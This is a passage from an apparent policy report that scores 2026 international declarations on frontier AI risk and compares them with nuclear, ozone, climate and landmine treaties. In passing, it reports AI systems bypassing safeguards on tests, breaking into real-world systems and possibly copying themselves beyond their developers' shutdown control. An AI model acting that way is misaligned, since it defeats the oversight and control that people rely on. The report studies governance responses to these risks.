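The Bridgetown scores are provisional because they rely on news agency accounts of the Call to Action.

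### Twenty countries ask for control

On 16 September, before world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also argued that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, uneven and impossible to verify.

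*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the UN's Scientific Panel warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling". The Panel had published a brief on AI agents that described the Hugging Face attack. None of the three briefs it was planning in July was about agents. Negotiators had twice removed early warning from the Panel's role, but it could still do something similar because it was free to choose its subjects. However, this brief came about two months after the attack.

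The same day, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a short statement with 18 other countries and the European Commission. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
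2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

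The Call for Control narrowly scores 3 for CONTENT. The leaders did not mention biological weapons or catastrophe, and called the risks only "serious". But they described recent cases of AI systems bypassing the safeguards on tests and breaking into real-world systems, and insisted that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Together these statements come much closer to naming loss of control than the General Assembly's phrase "human oversight".

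COMMITMENT is only 1 because the signatories asked for action without promising any. Even the request for mandatory tests is addressed to companies, although only a law could compel a company that refused. A government could sign without planning such a law. The third request also depends on thresholds that nobody has set. Ministers at Seoul had planned to propose some by February 2025, but the leaders did not assign that job to anyone.

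Safety is the only subject with its own paragraphs, so breadth is 1. Access for poorer countries appears in two subordinate clauses, one in the second request and one in a promise to address the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

The first list of signatories was unusually mixed for a text about frontier AI, with Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore alongside Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American or Caribbean country was on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. By 20 November the total had reached 32 states and the European Commission, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in Global Issues'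 *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Aguirre's figure of 22 countries is probably a count of the names on the first list, which include two Finns and the Commission's president, rather than of countries.

Some countries that had not signed wanted a different kind of action. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that the UK hoped to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc. In New York, French President Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls.

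Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted laws. Aguirre thought every country should license AI systems before developers build and release them, make companies liable for serious harm, and exclude those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. A government can impose most of these measures in its own market without waiting for a consensus text, but a country with no frontier developer cannot halt work done elsewhere.

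### The Security Council and a narrow deal

Two days later, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council has 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a resolution. France held the presidency, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France justified the meeting by arguing that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

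France convened the meeting as a briefing rather than a negotiation, so there is no agreed text to assess. The United States and China took opposite positions on global governance of AI, which would have made a resolution difficult.

Speakers from outside government were much more explicit about severe risk. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, listed catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the three major threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI might help someone develop biological weapons, and that its abilities might grow faster than developers could control them.

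Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, instead said that the biggest danger was an "asymmetry" of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned against fear-based stories about AI and wanted wider use of open-source tools. But he also suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents do, a stricter duty than any in that autumn's intergovernmental texts.

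All four speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents, though they disagreed about the size of the danger. A government that doubts loss of control will ever happen may still want to know when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers.

Amodei also proposed "narrow agreements" that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These would keep the focus on severe risk by leaving out other subjects, and would keep a wide membership because few governments would openly oppose them. Underdal's law would still limit how ambitious they could be. His proposals for verification and common tests would require much more of governments.

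The Center on International Cooperation also counted "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among that week's developments. The deal has only two parties, but their companies build most frontier models, and neither government had signed the Call for Control. The deal is modest evidence that the two can agree on one limited subject while rejecting each other's plans for global governance. "Incidents" could cover anything from a data leak to a model that escapes its operators, so the description does not establish whether the deal contains a severe-risk provision, and for that reason it has no score either.

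### What developers and governments promised in Paris

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Élysée calls the resulting text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The passage covers both main routes to catastrophe, a person misusing a model and a model acting against people's wishes, and has a CONTENT score of 3.

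Governments and companies signed the same document but made partly different promises.

| Promise | Who makes it | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments, researchers and developers | No deadline |
| Publish the findings of evaluations in a standard format | All signatories | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Support tests by independent evaluators | Frontier developers | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
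| Install mechanisms to shut models down | Frontier developers | Only operations "within their control" |
| Share information and build early warning systems | Governments, researchers and developers | A cooperation mechanism is only an idea to explore |
| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Whistleblowers need "reasonable grounds" |

As in Gilligan's model, Bahrain and Sierra Leone could sign without promising to install shutdown mechanisms in frontier models that they do not build.

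The most specific promise in the Paris text is on shutdown. Developers would install "fail-safe mechanisms" that work "during training and internal use" as well as after release. This wording covers tests like the one in which the July attack began. At Seoul, ministers had covered only commercially or publicly available models, which would have excluded that test.

Its weak point is the phrase "within their control". Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot shut down the copies on other people's computers, and it could not shut down a model that had copied itself to outside servers. The mechanism is therefore useful mainly before a model escapes, and only if someone decides in time to use it. The signatories did not say what should trigger a shutdown.

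Open-weight models were evidently a difficult issue. Developers acknowledged the danger that users would remove a model's safeguards, but promised only to recognise the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open development. The signatories include Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which have strong reasons to defend open models.

The Paris Call scores 3 for COMMITMENT because its signatories promised compliance with safety standards, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. Under the Call, the renamed network of safety institutes might also help make test methods comparable. But the signatories set no date for the framework and named nobody to check whether they kept their promises. The Call also scores 3 for breadth because it has separate paragraphs on legal liability and whistleblower protection, in addition to safety.

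The French AI safety group CeSIA criticized the Paris Call for doing too little to bind its signatories (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The text supports this criticism, since it sets no shared limits on acceptable risk and no penalty for a signatory that does nothing. Without shared limits, two developers can get the same test result and draw opposite conclusions. The signatories cited the company pledge from Seoul but did not repeat its final step, a promise to give up a model that developers could not make safe enough.

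In a later video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they could enter a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A large market such as the EU could put real pressure on a developer with this requirement, but a small country would have less bargaining power. The proposal is not in the Call itself.

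The Dutch government lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the UK as signatories. The companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc gave six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but adding Sakana AI. Support then grew to 17 states and ten developers by Gill's count on 20 November, and three days later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders".

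The United States took part through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google, one of the leading frontier developers, did sign another safety pledge that autumn. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that it joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

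### The same host, 21 months apart

France also hosted the February 2025 summit, whose Paris Statement said almost nothing about severe risk. RUSI described that summit as a turn to "boosterism" that revealed deep divisions in international AI governance. The two texts differ on nearly everything the scores cover.

| | Paris Statement (February 2025) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 9 at first |
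| Companies | None | 9 at first |
| US, UK and China | China only | UK only |
| Breadth | 5 | 3 |
| CONTENT | 1 | 3 |
| COMMITMENT | 1 | 3 |
| Company pledges made at Seoul | "We note the voluntary commitments" | Part of the groundwork for new commitments |

The provision became much stronger when the agenda became shorter, which critics of broad agendas can cite in their favor. But the group also shrank from 58 governments to nine, leaving fewer that might object to the words "loss of control", and the comparison cannot separate the two changes. The July attack had also made the danger easier to explain.

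The UK rejected the earlier text partly because it didn't address security enough, but signed the later one. China signed only the earlier text. Replacing general words with specific hazards may therefore have gained one important government's signature and lost another's, although Britain also had a new prime minister by then and China may have had other reasons not to sign. The United States signed neither text, so its absence is hard to attribute to either the vague or the specific wording.

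The Élysée version's list of earlier work shows what drafters still found useful. It includes the Hiroshima process, the company pledges from Seoul, the G7's discussion of AI at Évian, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control, but not the Bletchley Declaration or France's own Paris Statement. The Seoul pledges remained useful even though the New Delhi Declaration had omitted them nine months earlier. Companies had continued to publish frameworks under them in the meantime.

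### Safety and computing power in Bridgetown

The year's last large meeting on severe risk took place in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) had announced it only on 31 October. According to 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), Barbados and the UN co-hosted it, and more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. The organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. They left military uses of AI off the agenda and set aside a separate roundtable for access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

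The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. In it, participants urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI models under human control. They proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

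According to these accounts, the Call to Action has two main subjects. The demand for human control of frontier models earns a CONTENT score of 3, for the same reasons as the Call for Control. But Xinhua attributed that demand to the participants, and only the appeal for investment to the Call to Action itself. If the demand is not in the document, the CONTENT score could fall to 1. The COMMITMENT score is 1 because participants urged and proposed action on safety but did not undertake any.

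Global Issues reported that the organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. A government's presence in Bridgetown therefore does not show that it accepted every sentence of the Call to Action, and the text is not evidence of consensus among the countries there. The American and Chinese participants, for example, did not have to approve the words "human control".

Guterres used the occasion to ask member states for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year, with independent and credible oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to apply these. Gill described the proposal as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. This may make it easier to accept, but a developer in a country that ignored the framework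 would face no new duty.

Reports differ on how much Guterres asked for. Xinhua reported that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year, while allAfrica, republishing the UN's own news report, quoted a call to "begin discussions". A year is short for the General Assembly, which needed seven months just to agree on the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to keep pressing for it.

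On 24 November Guterres repeated the request to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, and described the possible integration of AI into nuclear command systems as "a recipe for catastrophe". The Bridgetown discussions had excluded that danger a day earlier. The Council was a more natural place to raise it, and excluding it from Bridgetown let governments there discuss civilian AI without arguing about their armed forces.

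### Did the promise of access bring in new supporters?

Defenders of broad agendas would expect Kenya, South Africa and Barbados to support action on severe risk because it came with something they wanted. The September and Bridgetown texts combine safety with access, and all three countries supported one of them. But the published texts and the reports of the meetings don't show that the access clauses were the reason for their support. They include no draft in which the three countries asked for those clauses, and no account of a government that would have refused without them.

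Kenya is the weakest evidence of a new alliance. It had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which both named loss of control. Both texts also covered capacity-building, so Kenya's record is consistent with issue linkage. But Kenya also helped found the network of safety institutes and tests AI models with foreign partners, so it may simply regard severe risk as its own problem.

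South Africa had endorsed neither of those texts, which makes its signature in September more interesting. It may have signed because of the access clauses, the summer's incidents or an invitation from Norway and Finland. In the clauses, the leaders asked for access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation" but promised no money, chips or deadline, so if South Africa made a concession in return, it got very little for it.

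The Paris Call, which offered less on access, gives a rough comparison. Its signatories mentioned making evaluation methods more accessible across regions, but not sharing AI's benefits more widely between rich and poor countries. Kenya and South Africa were missing from its first list, as defenders of broad agendas would predict. But 13 other countries were also missing from the first list of the Call for Control, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, and access can hardly have been decisive for them. Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, did sign. The November totals also rose to 17 and then 18, so the first list may reflect who attended or got approval in time.

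Barbados provides better evidence because its prime minister explained the connection. According to 谭, Mottley said that safety and inclusion were inseparable, since a country that could not understand and regulate AI systems could not protect its people. This is closer to Haas's account of linkage than to a trade between unrelated subjects. Barbados did not need a concession on another subject to care about safety, because its government regarded the ability to test and regulate AI as part of safety.

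There are practical reasons to agree. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. An AI agent that attacked a bank in a country without such a team might go unnoticed for longer. The UN's Scientific Panel gave another reason in a brief published the day before the summit. According to allAfrica, AI models can be less safe in some African languages and Caribbean creoles than in the languages their developers test most. If a model refused to help with a pathogen in English but complied in another language, local testers might be the first to find out.

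Work on one subject still does not automatically advance the other. A regional pool of GPUs could be used to test frontier models for safety, or only to run translation tools and farm forecasts. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but also that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, while the ministry's summary stressed good governance and a fairer distribution of benefits.

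Small states may also mean something different by control. When Mottley was asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and wanted it to be a condition of sale. The developers who signed the Paris Call promised to be able to shut down their own operations, and Mottley wanted customers to have that power too. A buyer's switch could protect a Barbadian bank from a faulty service, but it would not stop a model from running on servers in another country. The phrase "human control" is broad enough to cover both powers, which helps explain why countries with no frontier developer can support it and why they may later disagree about what it means.

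## What do nuclear, weapons and environmental treaties show about broad bargains?

Adding a subject to the negotiations worked best in the ozone treaty, where the added subject was aid from rich countries to help poorer ones make the cuts the treaty required. It has worked badly where governments had to approve every subject in one document by consensus. Limiting the agenda to one subject does not solve the problem of getting every government to agree, as the talks on autonomous weapons show.

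In the table, the "main provision" is the rule against the danger that led governments to negotiate the treaty. It is the closest equivalent to a severe-risk provision. Unlike the AI declarations, these treaties are binding.

| Treaty or talks | Main provision | Linked subjects | What has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | States without nuclear weapons must not acquire them | Peaceful nuclear energy, disarmament | The treaty and its inspections |
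| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Cuts in chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | A fund for developing countries | The cuts, which members made stricter |
| UN climate talks (since 1992) | Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions | Finance, adaptation, loss and damage | Wide membership and targets that each country sets for itself |
| Talks on autonomous weapons (since 2014) | Limits on weapons that select and attack targets without human control | None | The talks, but no rules |
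| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | A ban on antipersonnel mines | Help with clearance and care for survivors | The ban, though five countries have left |

### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may have nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

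States without nuclear weapons insisted on this exchange. In their drafts of August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and others wanted an obligation, and the final treaty has a separate article on disarmament. Just over 40 countries had ratified the treaty when it took effect in 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

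Countries had other reasons to join besides the linked promises. The United States already protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and many members could not have built a bomb anyway. The main provision has nonetheless held up well. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s.

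Offering peaceful nuclear technology was risky because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI bargain could have the same flaw if governments offered open-weight models in exchange for support, because users can remove those models' safeguards.

The NPT originally had a 25-year term. In 1995 its members made it permanent and, as part of the same package, adopted a resolution that Arab states wanted on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Twenty years later, the United States blocked agreement at a review conference over a proposal for a meeting on that zone (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). A concession that helped make the treaty permanent thus later prevented members from agreeing on how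 to carry out the treaty.

### The failed review of 2026

NPT members meet about every five years and try to agree on one document covering all the treaty's subjects. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the document forward. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three consecutive reviews had failed.

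Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failures of 2015, 2022 and 2026 on single regional issues and argues that review conferences should not focus on them. The final objections fit this account, which supports critics of broad agendas because each added subject gave one more government a reason to refuse the whole text. The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept the last draft, so agreement may have been close. Chatham House was less sure, because disputes over North Korea and Zaporizhzhia could also have prevented agreement.

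The package also prevented delegates from saving the parts they might have agreed on. On the last day the United States proposed turning seven paragraphs about the review process, which had nothing to do with Iran, into a separate decision. China called this "selective", Russia also rejected it, and the paragraphs failed with the rest of the package.

The document had already become much weaker on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific steps committing them to reduce their arsenals. References to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons also disappeared between the first draft and the last. A growing agenda cannot explain these losses, because the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. Underdal's law explains them better, since the states that would have had to act could each veto the text.

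One episode in the failed draft's negotiation supports the case for broad agendas. The United States tried to remove language supporting the treaty banning nuclear tests, but a large majority of members kept it in. A wide coalition can evidently defend a provision against a great power during drafting, although this one was never adopted because the draft did not reach consensus.

The NPT's legal obligations remain in force despite the failed reviews, and IAEA inspections do not depend on a review document. An AI declaration has no comparable legal obligations. More basically, the NPT's main provision restrains countries that lack the weapons, whereas a severe-risk provision on frontier AI mostly restrains the countries that already have the leading developers. The closest NPT counterpart to that AI provision is therefore the promise of disarmament, the part of the bargain that members have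 kept least well.

### Paying for the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol began with a much narrower subject. The 1987 text covered five CFCs and three halons, industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This layer protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries with low use could delay their cuts by ten years. Members also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members.

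About 30 parties, not including China and India, had ratified the Montreal Protocol when it took effect in January 1989. Both countries expected to need many more refrigerators and argued that the countries responsible for most of the damage should pay for costlier substitutes. In London in 1990 the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had joined, and the Protocol now has 198 parties.

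The controls became stricter as membership grew. At the London meeting, the parties agreed that rich countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, with narrow exceptions. Two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries stopped by 2010. In 2016 the parties extended the controls to HFCs, substitutes for CFCs that do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

The Montreal Protocol is the best historical evidence that a broader bargain can strengthen a provision and make it last, but other things changed at the same time. Scientists produced clearer evidence of ozone loss after 1987, and DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, decided to stop making the chemicals. The trade restrictions also gave China and India a reason to join apart from the fund. Still, both countries had asked for money, the parties budgeted for their membership, and both joined soon afterwards.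 This is much stronger evidence of issue linkage than anything in the record of the AI summits.

The design of the fund mattered as much as its size. Developing countries could spend the money only on replacing the harmful chemicals, so adding aid to the agenda helped carry out the treaty's main provision instead of competing with it. The parties also acknowledged in the London amendment that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this aid, so a donor that stopped paying would have weakened the controls it wanted.

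The parties have another advantage over the AI forums. If they fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds all of them. Since the London amendment, the vote also needs a majority among developing countries and a majority among the other parties. The parties have preferred consensus in practice, but a lone objector knows it can be outvoted.

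A fund for AI could copy some of this, for example by paying only for testing and incident response. But refrigerators work well without CFCs, so countries could give up the chemicals without losing the benefit. Frontier AI has no equally capable harmless substitute, since the knowledge that helps a model design medicines can also help it design pathogens. Officials could also measure CFCs in tonnes, whereas governments have not yet agreed on thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities. Paying China and India prevented real damage because both were going to become large users of CFCs. Most countries that want help with AI will not have a frontier developer soon, so winning their signatures would do less to reduce the danger.

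### Did finance slow down climate action?

The UN climate convention of 1992 covered finance and adaptation, meaning help to cope with a changing climate. But its first protocol, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, mainly limited rich countries' emissions. Finance and adaptation then became large subjects with their own funds and negotiators. In 2022 governments also agreed to create a fund for "loss and damage", the harm that countries can't avoid by adapting.

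Critics of broad agendas can find support in the two most recent annual climate conferences (COPs). At COP30 in Belém in 2025, more than 80 countries backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Negotiators kept the plan in a draft until the final hours, according to UN DESA's *Belém COP30 delivers climate finance boost*, then removed it, which weakened the text on emissions. They kept a call to triple adaptation finance and a goal of mobilising at least $1.3 trillion a year for climate action by 2035.

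The pattern was similar at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. Governments agreed on 36 agenda items, including finance and adaptation, but a dispute over fossil fuels prevented agreement on the main political text, the Antalya Pact, according to *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* (Hürriyet Daily News). The programme on cutting emissions was among the items that failed, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

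These results do not show that finance crowded out emissions. Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30* reports that the fossil-fuel plan was a "red line" for several countries with large fossil-fuel industries. They would have objected just as strongly at a meeting about that plan alone. According to Health Policy Watch, the plan's supporters produced only 7% of the world's fossil fuels. The governments with the most to give up could veto the plan, just as governments with frontier developers can veto proposals in AI negotiations.

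At the preparatory talks in Bonn in June 2026, negotiators failed to agree on either scaling up emission cuts or funding adaptation, according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026). If they had been giving up emission cuts in exchange for money, they should have made progress on funding. The same report describes finance as one of the greatest sources of tension, affecting the debates on adaptation and trade as well. Linking subjects can therefore cause delay because a dispute over one spreads to others, even if the emissions text is not weakened in a trade.

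Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, blame the European Union for the collapse in Antalya. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact explicitly mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite their disappointment over finance. European negotiators would no doubt give a different account. But if this one is right, the keenest supporters of the main provision refused to settle for a weak version and ended up with no new text.

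The case for the broad agenda rests on membership and on COP28 in Dubai in 2023. Governments there put the loss and damage fund into operation on the opening day. Two weeks later they all accepted a text calling for "transitioning away from fossil fuels", the first such text to cover fossil fuels as a whole. This order fits the theory that developing countries supported action on emissions once they had gained funding, though nobody has shown that the fund changed a particular government's position. The Dubai decision has also lasted in a weak form, since governments at COP30 still referred to it although they could not agree on a plan to carry it out.

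Funding gives the countries that receive it a reason to stay in a treaty, but not the countries that pay. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, which offered rich members little beyond emission limits. The United States left the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty since Kyoto, for the second time in January 2026. The climate record is therefore better evidence that broad bargains keep poorer countries in than that they reduce emissions. Global emissions are still higher than in 1992, and nobody knows how a narrow negotiation among the same countries would have gone.

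Universal membership also matters more for climate than for AI. Large developing countries produce a growing share of emissions, so a climate agreement without them would fail, whereas most frontier AI comes from two countries. Climate finance responds to damage that floods and droughts are already causing, while no group of countries is yet asking for compensation for an AI catastrophe.

### One subject and still no rules

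The talks on autonomous weapons come closest to a test of what happens when diplomats discuss a single AI danger. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members can add a separate protocol for each type of weapon and have adopted five, the latest in 2003. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members decided in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014.

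In 2023 members asked a group of government experts to write elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the group did not have to decide whether the result would be binding. Support for negotiating on the basis of the group's text grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

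Three weeks later the CCW's members met in Geneva to decide the next step. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the main proposals weakened roughly as follows:

1. Members would negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. They would negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
3. They would negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
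4. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still had the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer settled whether the result would be binding.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

This account of who objected to which word needs some caution, because Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the decisive meetings were closed. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that governments extended the process for two years without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, still called the result a "significant achievement".

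No other subject took time or attention away from autonomous weapons in these talks, yet the provision weakened much as severe-risk provisions have in broad AI texts. This suggests that such provisions can weaken without being crowded out. The case also gives some support to the argument for broad agendas, because the majority had nothing outside the subject to offer Russia or the United States. But it is hard to think of an offer that would have been enough, since both saw a military advantage in keeping their freedom of action.

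A single government cannot block an AI summit declaration in this way. Rules on frontier AI also concern companies, some of which have accepted limits that their own governments have not. The CCW talks are therefore a better guide to military AI than to commercial models, and most of the AI forums exclude military AI.

### Leaving the forum over landmines

The CCW has lost a subject to another forum before. In May 1996 its members tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign one. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

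The treaty has about 160 members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Its subject is narrow, but members that are able to must also help others clear mines and care for survivors. This made the ban a source of aid for countries such as Cambodia and Mozambique. As with the ozone fund, the aid went towards the same problem as the main provision.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack. Unlike mine-affected countries, they received little from the treaty that they would miss, although aid would probably not have outweighed that fear. A narrow agreement among willing states can last for decades and still lose members when their security changes.

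Some diplomats and campaigners want to repeat the Ottawa approach. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, warned of a breakaway treaty if the CCW talks failed. According to the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, experts in Geneva also discussed the mine ban in July 2026 as an example for containing extreme risks from AI.

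The comparison with landmines is weaker for frontier AI than it looks. A mine harms people near where it is laid, so Mozambique became safer when it cleared its own land, whatever Russia did. A pathogen designed with an American or Chinese model could reach every country that had signed a ban. Mines were also old, cheap weapons that most armies could do without, while many governments expect AI to determine which countries are strongest.

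### Conditions that recur

The size of a package matters less than whether its parts support one another. Payments linked to a treaty have helped most when recipients had to spend them on the main danger, as with the ozone fund and mine clearance. Climate finance has a wider purpose and has created its own disputes, and sharing peaceful nuclear technology has sometimes helped countries move towards the weapons the NPT was meant to prevent.

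Separate protocols and decisions limit the damage from a dispute. The ozone controls are in their own protocol, under a more general 1985 convention, and governments in Antalya could adopt 36 items even though the pact had failed. NPT members did not have this option in 2026. But separation weakens the linkage between issues, as it did in the Tokyo Round of trade talks. In Antalya, finance went ahead without the programme on emissions. The ozone protocol avoided this by including both the fund and the controls, while allowing members to tighten the schedule for each chemical separately.

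Several of these treaties also have a permanent source of expertise. Scientific panels report on the ozone layer at least every four years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has reviewed climate science since 1988, and the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Expert reports keep a danger on the agenda but do not remove vetoes, and in Bonn many countries complained of "coordinated attacks" by fossil-fuel interests on climate science. The CCW's expert group, by contrast, consists of government delegates and needs a new mandate every few years. AI now has two scientific reports that resemble the climate panel's work, but no counterpart to the nuclear inspectors.

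A majority has a credible exit when everyone knows it can take a subject elsewhere or outvote an objector. Such an exit produced the mine ban, and the possibility of a vote probably helped the ozone controls. The threat did not move Russia in November 2026, since a government that doesn't intend to join a breakaway treaty has little to fear from one. In 2017 governments used a similar exit to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It has more than 70 members, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. The first lists of signatories for the Call for Control and the Paris Call had the same gap.

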